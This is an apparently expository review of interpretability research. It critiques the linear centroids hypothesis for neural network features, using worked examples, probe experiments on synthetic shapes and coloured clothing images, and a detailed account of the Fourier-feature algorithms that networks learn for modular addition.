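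Regularisation, which penalises large weights or derivatives, can reduce the freedom to add g, but it may do so by driving the centroid to zero. In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers with a limit on the size of the Jacobian and constant term at each training input. They proved that, for data a model can fit one example at a time, the classifier with the lowest loss has a Jacobian whose rows are all multiples of the input. Its centroid is therefore also a multiple of the input, which ties centroids to data more directly than the lemma does. With a softmax loss, however, that multiple is zero. If the rows did not sum to zero, subtracting their average from each row would make the Jacobian smaller without changing the probabilities, so the best classifier under the limit must have rows that sum to zero. The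 logits also cancel in the idealised solution to modular addition.

Taking the centroid after the softmax does not help, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and so the gradient of their sum is zero everywhere. Summing the logarithms of the probabilities might fix this, since they do not change when g is added to the logits and their gradients do not generally cancel.

### Hidden sub-components and radii

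The hypothesis refers to more than one centroid space, so its defenders can reply that the whole network is a poor choice of sub-component. Researchers could compute centroids for hidden layers or blocks, combine several of them, and add the radii, which together with the centroids define a power diagram. This is probably the best reply, and it fully answers the first example, because the hidden layer's centroids differ between the two flat ranges (0 and 2).

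The radii also separate the two ranges. Walker and colleagues leave radii for future research in the centroid paper, but the sparse-data paper by Walker and colleagues gives a formula for a whole network that acts as J(x)x + b(x) near the input x:

radius = ‖μ(x)‖² + 2 × (the sum of the entries of b(x))

For f, the radius is 0 when x is negative, 1 between 0 and 1, and 2 above 1. These numbers do not have the geometric meaning they have for a single layer because, according to the sparse-data paper, the centroids and radii of several layers together do not reproduce the network's regions. For f at the input −1, the power diagram formula gives 1 for the correct region, 3 for the middle one and −1 for the region above 1, so it selects the wrong region.

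Neither suggestion helps with the linear network, because its radius is also the same everywhere. In the softmax case, radii also introduce an ambiguity, because adding 5 to every logit raises the radius by 10K but leaves the probabilities and the centroid unchanged.

Walker and colleagues' language-model experiments avoid the softmax problem because they use single MLP blocks, which end before the logits. But the centroid still weights all of a sub-component's outputs equally, so it depends on how those outputs are scaled. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. Doing this to the third neuron of the three-neuron toy layer moves the layer's centroid at the input (2, 1) from (2, 2) to (−16, 11). It can also change the direction that represents a feature. If the second and third neurons switch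 on together, the centroid moves along w₂ + w₃ = (1, 0) before the change and along w₂ + 10w₃ = (−17, 9) after it.

This rescaling does not affect a complete MLP block, because the block contains both the incoming and the outgoing weights. In GPT-2, however, the sum over the block's outputs has a problem similar to the softmax shift. Every later layer receives the residual stream through a normalisation step that first subtracts the average of the vector's entries, so adding the same number to every entry has no effect on later computation. The block's centroid is the gradient of the sum of its outputs, and the subtraction removes exactly that sum. Subtracting the average of each neuron's outgoing weights from those weights would therefore leave GPT-2's predictions unchanged but make the block's centroid zero at every input.

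In the trained model, a neuron's outgoing weights need not sum to zero, so the centroids of GPT-2's blocks can still distinguish inputs. Each centroid is a weighted sum of the neurons' input weights, and it changes when different neurons become active. But the factor multiplying each neuron's input weights includes the sum of its outgoing weights, which does not measure how much later layers use that neuron. So even if these centroids separate inputs, that would not show that they capture downstream use. The argument does not carry over directly to Llama-3.1-8B, because its normalisation rescales the vector without subtracting its average.

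Yao and colleagues proved a general result that covers these cases. If the truth of a claim about a network's internal representation can change when the parameters change but the network's function doesn't, the claim is about the parameters and not the function. They accept the objection that training yields one particular set of parameters, and that the geometry of those parameters is a fact about that network. But they think any more general claim requires showing that the geometry is stable across random seeds and training runs. Centroids could be stable in this way, since training may favour some parameter settings over others that compute the same function.

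### Making the hypothesis falsifiable

Researchers can choose which sub-component to examine, which protects the hypothesis from these examples but also makes it hard to refute. GPT2-Large has 36 layers, which gives 666 possible runs of consecutive layers, even before counting attention and MLP blocks separately. A feature that is missing from one centroid space might appear in another. Researchers could also redefine the feature after seeing the results, which is the weakness Lee and colleagues identify in the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis.

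The proposed remedy is to fix the model, location, feature and data before the test, and this would also work for centroids. The formal version defines the feature by a label for every input, a way of scoring errors, and the largest average error allowed when an affine map recovers the labels.

A prediction about centroids has to specify where the sub-component begins and ends, what weight each output receives, whether the centroids should separate or lie along a line, and how closely they should fit that pattern. For a network that sorts images by shape and ignores their colour, a prediction could be that a linear probe on the centroids of a named block identifies squares in new images with at least 95% accuracy, but identifies red images no better than chance. Both parts are necessary, because a probe on activations might identify squares that accurately but also identify red images better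 than chance. If either part of the prediction were false, that would count against the hypothesis for that network and sub-component.

Testing whether a network uses a feature requires an intervention, which is harder with centroids than with activations. A researcher can replace an activation and let the rest of the network run, but a network does not compute centroids to produce its output. Changing a centroid means changing the input, an activation or the weights, and any of these changes may also affect the output in ways that don't involve the centroid. A researcher could disable neurons that move the centroids along the proposed direction, then compare the effect with that of disabling other neurons that change the activations by a similar amount.

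A universal version of the hypothesis would be easier to refute. It would be false if interventions showed that a network uses some feature, but none of the network's centroid spaces represented that feature. The linear network is already a counterexample, so anyone defending a universal version has to state in advance which networks and features it excludes.

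## Experiments on small networks with features chosen in advance

Small networks make the hypothesis easier to test because researchers can design the task, and so decide before training which properties of the input should matter. Walker and colleagues did this with points in a plane and with coloured pictures of clothing.

### Points inside and outside a star

In the plane experiment, Walker and colleagues trained a fully connected ReLU network to classify points as inside or outside a star-shaped polygon. The network has two inputs and one output, so the centroid of the whole network is the gradient of the output. When they plotted the centroids of points sampled along the star's edges, the centroids separated along straight lines. Before training, the centroids were arranged much like the input points. During training they slowly moved and lined up, and the alignment was visible before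 they reached their final positions.

Many boundaries between the trained network's linear regions run roughly parallel to the star's edges. Crossing a boundary moves the centroid perpendicular to that boundary, so the centroids of several regions along one edge should fall on a line perpendicular to that edge.

However, any network that classifies the points accurately would produce much the same lines, however its hidden layers worked. A function's gradient is perpendicular to the curves on which the function is constant. The output is constant along the border between "inside" and "outside", which in an accurate network follows the star's edges. Suppose one edge lies on the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 3 and the output near it is 4(x₁ + 2x₂ − 3). The gradient, and therefore the centroid, is then (4, 8). If the output is steeper further along the edge, with 6 in place of 4, the centroid there is (6,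 12). Both are multiples of (1, 2), which is perpendicular to the edge. An edge on the line 3x₁ − x₂ = 5 would give multiples of (3, −1).

The lines therefore give little support to the hypothesis beyond the fact that the network learned the star. They also distinguish one edge from another, whereas Walker and colleagues expected the network to learn the inside and the outside as features. Two points just either side of the same edge, one inside the star and one outside, have centroids that point the same way.

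The positions of the neurons' boundaries are better evidence than accuracy, which does not guarantee them. A linear classifier can divide the plane along a straight line where no neuron has a boundary. In the trained network, the boundaries of the third-layer neurons traced the star's outline, and each second-layer neuron's boundary ran along one of the star's outer edges. Walker and colleagues take this to mean that the second layer captures something coarser, the three sectors of the plane outside the star.

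To check this, they replaced ReLU with the smoother GELU and plotted the second-layer centroids using t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional vectors to two dimensions while keeping close neighbours close. The centroids formed clusters that matched the three sectors. But points in the same sector are already near each other, and with GELU, nearby inputs have similar centroids. The same plot for an untrained network would show how much of the clustering comes from the positions of the inputs. t-SNE also does not preserve straight lines, so the plot cannot show whether the sectors correspond to linear directions.

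Walker and colleagues also disabled individual neurons and measured how far the centroid moved, relative to its original length, at each point on a grid. Third-layer neurons had an effect around the star's whole outline. The experiment measured changes in the centroids, not in the classification, so it does not establish that the network relies on those neurons to tell points inside the star from points outside it.

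The visual results changed little under some changes of design. Replacing ReLU with GELU in the trained network barely altered the arrangement of the centroids, and a network trained with GELU from the start produced similar lines. Walker and colleagues found the same patterns with a bowtie and with a Reuleaux triangle, a rounded triangle whose sides are arcs of circles. The perpendicular to the Reuleaux triangle turns through 60° along each side, so a network that followed the curve closely should spread each side's centroids over a fan of directions. A measure of straightness would show whether they form a fan or a line, but the published evidence for all three shapes consists of plots, in which such differences are hard to judge.

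A related experiment on handwritten digits compares centroids with activations. Walker and colleagues gradually blended one image into another and, at each step, estimated how many dimensions the centroids of nearby inputs spread over. The estimate fell more between a 3 and a 6 than between a 4 and a 9, which they attribute to 3 and 6 being more distinct. Activations showed no such difference. Parallel boundaries between classes would explain the fall, since they confine centroids to fewer directions. However, two pairs of digits are too few to establish a pattern.

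### Coloured clothing

Both coordinates help to determine whether a point is inside the star, so the polygon experiments cannot show whether centroids leave out characteristics that a network does not use. Walker and colleagues tested this with FashionMNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. They gave each picture one of ten colours and used six levels of correlation between colour and category. Colour alone is enough to identify the category when the two are fully correlated, but is no help when they are uncorrelated.

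At each level, they trained five networks for ten passes through the data, each from different random starting weights. Each network had three convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the picture, followed by a two-layer classifier that produced ten logits. They then trained linear probes for three passes to identify the colour from either the activations entering the classifier or the classifier's centroids. The two kinds of vector have the same length, so the probes were the same size.

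Walker and colleagues report that centroids suppressed the spurious colour direction, so probes on centroids were less likely to pick up colour than probes on activations. They give the accuracies only as plotted curves, with the mean and standard deviation over the five networks at each level.

A rising curve does not by itself show that the centroids encode colour, because a centroid probe can become more accurate as the correlation rises without detecting colour. Suppose the centroids reveal the clothing category perfectly but nothing else about the picture. If a share c of the pictures have their category's colour and the rest have one of ten colours chosen at random, a probe that always guesses the category's colour is right for a share c + (1 − c)/10 of them. That is 10% at c = 0, 55% at c = 0.5 and 100% at c = 1. Researchers can avoid this problem by training and testing the probes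 on randomly coloured pictures, whatever the correlation in the network's training data.

When colour and category are uncorrelated, low accuracy on centroids might mean that they correctly leave out a characteristic the classifier ignores, or that they lose information more generally. The centroid of a two-layer ReLU classifier adds up the input weights of the active neurons, each multiplied by sᵢ, the sum of that neuron's ten outgoing weights. If a red shirt and a blue shirt activate the same neurons, their centroids are identical, even if colour changes the logits by changing how strongly those neurons respond.

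A probe for clothing category on the same centroids would help distinguish these explanations, because an accurate classifier must use category information. High accuracy for category with chance accuracy for colour would suggest that the centroids filter out colour specifically, while low accuracy for both would suggest that they lose information more generally. Three passes may also be too few to train a probe fully if the centroids' entries are much smaller than those of the activations, so researchers should train the probes on centroids and on activations until accuracy stops improving.

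### Untrained networks, separate logits and changed colours

A linear probe can often read colour from a network that has not been trained. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) used images that each combined a shape, a texture and a colour, with ten options for each. A linear probe identified colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, a standard image classifier. Training the network to classify shape or texture reduced probe accuracy for colour but left it above chance. A probe on the FashionMNIST activations could therefore succeed largely because random filters preserve colour.

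Results of this kind have come to be called *dead salmon*, after a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a sentiment probe that did better than chance on a language model with random weights, and recommends comparing every finding with the same analysis of a randomised network. Walker and colleagues make this comparison for their saliency maps but not for the colour probes. If probes could read colour from the centroids of untrained networks but not from those of trained ones, training would be responsible for the filtering, as the hypothesis suggests. If they failed equally on both, colour would probably be unreadable from the centroids of any network of this design.

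A separate concern is that adding the same amount to all ten logits does not change the loss, as *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) points out. With the usual cross-entropy loss and plain gradient descent, each factor sᵢ, the sum of a neuron's outgoing weights, therefore keeps the random value it had before training. The gradient for each logit is its predicted probability, minus 1 if the category is correct. For three categories with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, where the first is correct, the gradients are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which sum to zero. The updates to a neuron's outgoing weights are proportional to these gradients, so they also sum to zero.

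Walker and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that scales the step for each weight separately, so sᵢ can drift in their networks. But the loss does not push sᵢ to reflect how much the classifier relies on a neuron. The centroids still depend on what the network learned, through the input weights and which neurons are on.

Researchers could instead compute a separate gradient for each of the ten logits, then subtract the average gradient from each to remove any shift they share. If a probe could read colour from these adjusted gradients but not from the centroids, the summing would have hidden the colour. If it failed on both, the case for filtering would be stronger. The ten gradients have ten times as many numbers as one centroid, so the probe could also memorise more easily. A standard check is to see how well the same probe learns randomly assigned labels, as *Geometrically Disentangling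 Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes for language models.

The correlation in a network's training data is a poor guide to whether the network uses colour. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, Hermann and Lampinen's networks favoured colour. When only one characteristic was fully predictive, training generally made a correlated characteristic harder to decode, by about the same amount at most levels of correlation. The correlated characteristic became slightly easier to decode than before training only when the two matched in 90% of pictures. A FashionMNIST network trained at a moderate correlation may therefore treat colour much as one trained on random colours does.

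Randomly recolouring the test pictures would directly measure how much the network uses colour, since the clothing stays the same and any change in the predictions must come from the colour. For similar tests that alter pixels, Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the change in probabilities or accuracy instead of logits. Researchers could also delete the colour direction from the classifier's input, as in amnesic probing. They would again measure the change in the network's predictions, because Tiwari and colleagues found that removing directions that only their probe weighted heavily mainly disturbed the probe's own output.

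Recolouring could also expose the opposite error, in which centroids reveal a colour that has no effect on the output. For example, a network might output the brightness of a patch that is either pure red or pure blue, with r and b as the two intensities. If it computes max(r, b), its gradient is (1, 0) for red patches and (0, 1) for blue ones, so the centroid identifies the colour perfectly even though the output does not depend on it. If it computes r + b, the outputs are the same, but the centroid is (1, 1) for both colours.

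A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the first function does use colour, to select which intensity to pass on. But if that counts as using colour, then colour would not be spurious just because it is uncorrelated with the label. Walker and colleagues computed centroids only for the classifier, so their test would not detect this kind of switching in the convolutional layers.

The experiment would be more decisive if it measured, at all six levels of correlation, how many predictions change when the pictures are recoloured and how accurately a probe predicts colour from the centroids of randomly coloured pictures. If centroids reflect what the network uses, the two numbers should rise together, even if a probe on activations is accurate at every level.

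## How networks that learn modular addition work

The clothing experiments leave open whether the trained networks used colour. There is less uncertainty with modular addition, because researchers can infer from the mathematics which features a network probably needs, and they have confirmed by intervention that trained networks use them. They can then test a new account of what features are by checking whether it identifies these features.

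### The task and grokking

Adding two numbers modulo p means dividing their sum by p and keeping the remainder. With p = 7, the numbers run from 0 to 6, and 3 + 5 gives 1, because 8 leaves a remainder of 1. A modular addition network takes two numbers a and b and outputs a logit for each candidate answer c. It usually receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so it has to learn from examples that 4 comes after 3.

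The numbers modulo p wrap around like the hours on a clock face, so sines and cosines are natural features for the task. If each number is a point on a circle, adding 2 to any number rotates its point by the same angle. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a few sine and cosine waves can therefore replace a table of p × p separate answers, although a network need not follow the formula literally.

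The task is also a standard example of grokking, which Power and colleagues first reported in 2022. In grokking, a network's test accuracy jumps long after the network has fitted its training data. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low for about 10,000 passes through the data before rising to nearly 100%. They used weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, their networks did not grok. With enough training data, training and test loss fell together.

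### Addition as rotation

The algorithm begins by placing each number a on a circle, at the point (cos(2πka/p), sin(2πka/p)). The whole number k is the frequency, which sets how many times the sequence 0, 1, 2, … goes round the circle before it returns to its start. These sines and cosines are the Fourier features. For p = 7 and k = 1, they are:

| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
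| Cosine | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Sine | 0 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.43 | −0.43 | −0.97 | −0.78 |

The network then has to find the point for a + b. Writing A for 2πka/p and B for 2πkb/p, the standard trigonometric identities are:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 3 + 5, the cosine is (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) ≈ 0.62 and the sine is (0.43)(−0.22) + (−0.90)(−0.97) ≈ 0.78, which is the point for the number 1. The wrap-around needs no separate step because a full turn returns to the same point.

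Finally, the network compares this point with the point for each candidate c. Their dot product is cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. The logits add up these values over several frequencies:

logit(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

For 3 + 5 modulo 7, they are:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 only | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
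| k = 2 only | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| k = 1, 2 and 3 together | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to choose the right answer here, but the numbers next to that answer on the circle score almost as high. Each frequency puts different numbers next to each other, so adding several frequencies widens the correct answer's lead. This matters more for larger moduli. With p = 113 and one frequency, the correct answer would lead by only 0.0015.

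Nanda and colleagues found this algorithm by examining their network's weights and activations. The network mainly used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each frequency, they found two directions in the MLP activations that tracked the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b. The cosine and sine explained 93–98% of the variance along those directions. A weighted sum of five cosines, as in the formula above, explained 95% of the variance in the logits.

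Their interventions are stronger evidence that the network depends on these features. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing all the other frequencies lowered it by 70%. When they removed the ten directions from the MLP activations, the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is higher than the loss from giving every answer the same probability.

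### Clocks and pizzas

The identities for A + B require the network to multiply a feature of a by a feature of b. Attention can do this because its weights depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied transformers with constant attention weights. They concluded that these use a different algorithm, which they named the "pizza". They called the algorithm that multiplies the "clock".

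The pizza algorithm starts from the same circle but takes the midpoint of the two numbers' points, which requires only addition. With p = 7 and k = 1, these four pairs all have the sum 1:

| Pair | Midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | (−0.90, −0.43) | 1 |
| 0, 1 | (0.81, 0.39) | 0.90 |
| 3, 5 | (−0.56, −0.27) | 0.62 |
| 2, 6 | (0.20, 0.10) | 0.22 |

The midpoints for a given sum lie on one line through the centre of the circle, some on each side of the centre. Each sum has its own line, and together the lines divide the disc into slices. The network has to identify which line a midpoint is on, regardless of its side of the centre.

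Absolute values make this possible, and two ReLU neurons can compute one, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). Let x be the sum of the two numbers' cosines and y the sum of their sines. A version of the algorithm that Zhong and colleagues give computes:

α = |x| − |y|

β = (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2

logit(c) = α cos(2πkc/p) + β sin(2πkc/p)

For 3 and 5, x is −1.12 and y is −0.54, which gives α = 0.58 and β = 0.77. The correct answer, 1, has the largest logit, 0.96, and 2 has the next largest, 0.62. The midpoint's angle is either half the angle for a + b or half a turn away from that. The method works because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, so it doubles the midpoint's angle, which gives the angle for a + b in both cases.

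The logits of the pizza algorithm are approximately

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the clock's logit. The logits therefore separate the possible answers less clearly when the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, as 2 and 6 are. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart. They trained networks to add modulo 59 and restricted the constant-attention network to one circle at a time. The pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variance in its logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula. The network answered 32.8% of pairs correctly with one circle and 91.4% with three, so the circles make up for one another's weak pairs. A network with ordinary attention reached 100% with three circles.

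Zhong and colleagues also varied how much ordinary attention a network kept. Networks that kept little tended to use the pizza algorithm and those that kept more tended to use the clock, with a fairly sharp change between them. Some networks solved the task without circles, placing the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. Fourier features on a circle are therefore common but not guaranteed, so researchers need to check for them in each network they use as a test case.

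### Two algorithms or one

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that the clock and the pizza are not separate algorithms. They start from an earlier finding by McCracken and colleagues about the neurons in the first MLP layer. The sum inside each neuron's ReLU is approximately

cos(A + φ) + cos(B + φ′)

where φ and φ′ are fixed phases, which shift the two waves. If the phases are equal, this expression can be rewritten as

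(cos A + cos B) cos φ − (sin A + sin B) sin φ

If each neuron's two phases are equal, all neurons with the same frequency depend on the same two numbers, cos A + cos B and sin A + sin B. These are twice the coordinates of the midpoint in the pizza algorithm, so the pairs (a, b) fill a disc. If the phases differ, the neurons generally depend on all four of cos A, sin A, cos B and sin B. The pairs then lie on a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface with one circle for a and one for b. Adding the coordinates of the two circles maps the torus onto the disc.

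Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined the trained models published by Zhong's team and found the disc in both the supposed clock and the pizza. In each, two directions explained more than 99% of the variance in the sums inside the ReLUs at one frequency. A network that received the two numbers' vectors side by side formed a torus instead, with about a quarter of the variance along each of four directions. The researchers then trained 703 networks of each design and compared where the neurons responded most strongly. The distance between the distributions was 0.02–0.03 for the two kinds of transformer, and 0.17–0.21 between either kind and the side-by-side network.

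This is good evidence that the two transformers have similar geometry in their first MLP layer, but it doesn't establish that they use the same algorithm. The small difference between them was still statistically significant, and some neurons in the ordinary transformers also responded to the angle for a + b before their ReLU, which suggests that attention had done some of the multiplication. Zhong's team had instead measured how much the logits depend on a − b, and on that measure the two kinds of transformer overlapped substantially in the newer study. The clock and the pizza therefore look more like two ends of a range than distinct types.

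Similar features appear in networks that do more than add two numbers. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on problems such as b = 17, b + 19 = ?, modulo 59. The sums inside its MLP neurons closely matched the expression with two phases, and the part of the network that does the addition was 99.94% accurate on its own. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), an image generator learned to draw the sum of two numbers from pictures of them. Its attention layer contained separate waves for the two numbers, and the next block contained the products of those waves.

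### How neurons combine

A network with one hidden layer gets its accuracy by combining the outputs of many neurons, each unreliable on its own. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained such a network with 512 ReLU neurons to add modulo p = 23. Each neuron's input weights formed a cosine wave over the 23 numbers. Up to a scale factor, the weight for the number j was cos(2πkj/p + φ), where k is the neuron's frequency and φ its phase. The output weights formed a wave with the same frequency and twice the phase, cos(2πkc/p + 2φ) for each possible answer c.

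The effect of this doubling is easiest to see if the neurons square their input instead of applying a ReLU. One neuron's contribution to the logit for c is then proportional to

cos²(πk(a − b)/p) · [cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) + 2cos(2πkc/p + 2φ) + cos(2πk(a + b + c)/p + 4φ)]

Only the first term in the brackets always peaks at the correct answer. The other two depend on the neuron's phase. For 3 + 5 modulo 7 with k = 1, the correct answer is 1, but a neuron with φ = 0 contributes most to 0 (1.26, compared with 0.79 to 1). Adding two neurons with phases of 60° and 120° cancels the unwanted terms exactly. Together, the three neurons contribute 1.17 to the correct answer and at most 0.73 to any other. In the trained network, the phases at each frequency were spread almost evenly around the circle, so the same cancellation occurred among many neurons.

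The factor that depends on a − b doesn't cancel. When all frequencies contribute equally, it adds smaller peaks at 2a and 2b. For 3 and 5 modulo 7, the logits are 1.25 at the correct answer, 0.375 at 6 and 3, and −0.5 elsewhere. The team call the result a "flawed indicator function", since a perfect one would have a single peak.

This explanation depends little on the choice of nonlinearity. When He and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in the trained network with x², x⁴ or |x|, it remained 100% accurate. With x or x³, accuracy fell to about 4%, roughly what guessing would give. The functions x and x³ are odd (they change sign when their input does), and the evenly spread phases cancel their useful contribution. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves a related result for ReLU networks with random, independent phases for a and b. If each output phase is the sum of the two input phases,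 the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained networks with 256 ReLU neurons to add modulo 97. The input weights were close to square waves, which switch between one positive and one negative value, rather than smooth waves. Each of these neurons mainly indicates which half of the circle a number is on, so the network needs neurons with different phases to locate the number more exactly. The output weights were still close to cosines, and their phases matched the sum of the input phases almost perfectly in the 212 strongly periodic neurons. Swaroop also built 256-neuron networks by hand, and those with square input waves were slightly more accurate than those with cosines (98.5% against 97.9%).

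It is unclear why these networks learned square waves while those of He and colleagues learned cosines. Swaroop suggests that ReLU, strong weight decay or their combination may be responsible, but ReLU alone cannot explain the difference because both teams used it. The difference matters for testing features. A square wave also contains weaker waves at odd multiples of its main frequency, so a measurement that assumes one pure frequency per neuron would miss part of what these neurons encode.

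### When the features appear

He and colleagues also studied how a neuron comes to have one frequency. At the start of training, its random weights contain a little of every frequency. They proved that when the starting weights are small, these components at first grow almost independently. A component grows faster if it starts out larger and if its output phase starts close to twice its input phase. Its growth speeds up as it gets larger, so one frequency soon dominates.

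The features begin to form well before test accuracy jumps. Nanda and colleagues tracked their network's loss with only the five frequencies used by the final network, and with those five removed. They inferred that the network mostly memorised its training pairs for the first 1,400 passes, then gradually built the Fourier algorithm until about pass 9,400. Test accuracy jumped only afterwards, as weight decay removed the rest of the memorised solution.

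Swaroop's results suggest that much of the structure is present even earlier. One network had just reached 99% accuracy on its training data, but its test accuracy was below 0.01%. Swaroop measured each neuron's main frequency and phases, then replaced its weights with perfect waves of the same frequency and phases. The new network answered 81% of test pairs correctly. The same procedure raised accuracy from 0.23% to 95.5% in a network that never grokked because 30% of its training labels were wrong.

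However, the replacement can amplify a pattern that is very weak in the original network, because it discards all other frequencies and gives every neuron equal weight. Only seven neurons in the noisy network were strongly periodic, far too few to reach 95.5% by themselves. The result shows that the weights contain enough information to reconstruct the algorithm, but the original network was not yet using it successfully.

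Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, measured the change in the hidden activations directly. Their "Fourier fraction" is the share of the activations' variance that depends only on a + b. In 20 networks learning addition modulo 31, this fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.12 and test accuracy rose from zero to over 90%, while the training loss varied by less than 8%. A new output layer, fitted to the hidden activations using only the training pairs, reached 90% test accuracy more than 3,000 steps before the network did.

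A Fourier fraction of 0.12 sounds low, but even an ideal network that squares its inputs scores only 0.4. The reason is that

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½cos 2A + ½cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

The variance of each wave is proportional to the square of its coefficient, so cos(A + B) accounts for 1/(¼ + ¼ + 1 + 1), or two fifths, of the variance. Much of the activity in a network that solves the task perfectly therefore depends on something other than the sum. The other waves are by-products of the multiplication, and they cancel or shrink when the output layer combines the neurons.

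### What a direction means on a circle

In most of these networks, the natural unit is a circle, which needs two dimensions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a two-dimensional feature as reducible if, after a suitable rotation and shift, it splits into two statistically independent parts or into parts that are never active together. A circle does not split in either way, so it is irreducible. With p = 7, for example, a cosine of 0.62 leaves only two possible values for the sine, 0.78 and −0.78, so the coordinates are not independent, and rotating the axes does not make them independent.

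A single direction in the circle's plane does not capture the whole feature. The cosine has the same value for 1 and 6, for 2 and 5, and for 3 and 4. A slightly rotated direction would give each number its own value, but the network would still need the points' positions along the other axis to rotate them. No direction in the plane is preferred either, since the neurons' phases are spread around the circle. Engels and colleagues therefore call such a feature linear in the sense that it lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace, even though it is not a single direction.

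Walker and colleagues state their hypothesis in terms of "linear directions", which leaves open whether two directions that span a circle's plane count as one feature, as two, or as a counterexample. The answer also depends on what researchers expect the directions to do. In the pizza's disc, pairs with the same sum lie on a line. But the lines for all seven sums cross at the centre, so no linear classifier can separate the four pairs that sum to 1, for example, from the rest. Once the network has computed the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b, all pairs with the same sum share one point on a circle. A linear classifier can separate each point from the other six, but the seven points do not lie on a line.

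Researchers testing for a feature in these networks should therefore specify its frequency, whether it is the position of a, b or a + b, and whether finding it requires both the cosine and the sine.

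## Centroids and other gradient measures on modular addition

Modular addition would be a good test of the linear centroids hypothesis, because researchers already know which Fourier features trained networks use. Walker and colleagues do not run this test in the paper that proposes the hypothesis, and no one appears to have published a direct test by early December 2026. The closest evidence comes from two other papers by the same group, which track centroids while networks learn modular addition, and from studies that apply other gradient measures to the task.

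### Centroid alignment

Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *GrokAlign*, call a network centroid-aligned at an input x if μ(x) = cx for some number c. To measure how close a network comes to this, they take the cosine of the angle between the input and its centroid:

alignment = x·μ(x) / (‖x‖ ‖μ(x)‖)

The three-neuron toy layer has the centroid (2, 2) at the input (2, 1), which gives an alignment of 0.95. At the input (1, −1), the centroid is (1, 0) and the alignment is 0.71.

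They expect alignment because an earlier version of the proof in their sparse-data paper shows that limiting the size of the Jacobian makes the best classifier's centroids multiples of its training inputs. They conclude that Jacobian alignment causes grokking, and that penalizing the Jacobian's size, a method they also call GrokAlign, should make grokking happen sooner. On a set of handwritten digits, networks trained with the penalty reached 85% test accuracy in 7.56 times fewer steps.

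The paper also connects alignment to feature learning through the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. A network is learning features when this kernel changes. For a small network with one output, the dot product x·μ(x) changes at a rate given by a weighted sum of kernel values. Walker and colleagues inferred feature learning from a changing dot product, but a constant, non-zero kernel can also make the dot product change. Their 2026 paper on sparse data corrects this by requiring the rate itself to change after the network's errors on the training data have stopped changing.

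For modular addition, Walker and colleagues used the one-layer transformer and training setup of Nanda and colleagues, and added the penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. They computed alignment for the map from token embeddings to the network's output. Alignment changed along with test accuracy, though less clearly than in their other experiments. The penalty did not speed up grokking. They published the alignment only as curves.

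Their explanation is that the transformer tends to learn an algorithm, while the penalty favours a "classification style" solution. As evidence, they tracked the Gini coefficients of the embedding and unembedding matrices, which are high when a few frequencies dominate. With the penalty, the coefficients stayed low. When they froze both matrices at their starting values, the transformer grokked earlier with the penalty than with weight decay alone.

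Neither result shows that these networks lack Fourier features. Nanda's team used 128-dimensional embeddings for 113 numbers, and 113 random vectors of that size are almost certainly linearly independent. A linear map can therefore turn frozen random embeddings into any function of the number, including a cosine, so the next layer can compute Fourier features even if the embeddings don't contain them. Low Gini coefficients show that the features are not in the embeddings, but researchers would have to examine the MLP neurons to find out whether they are elsewhere.

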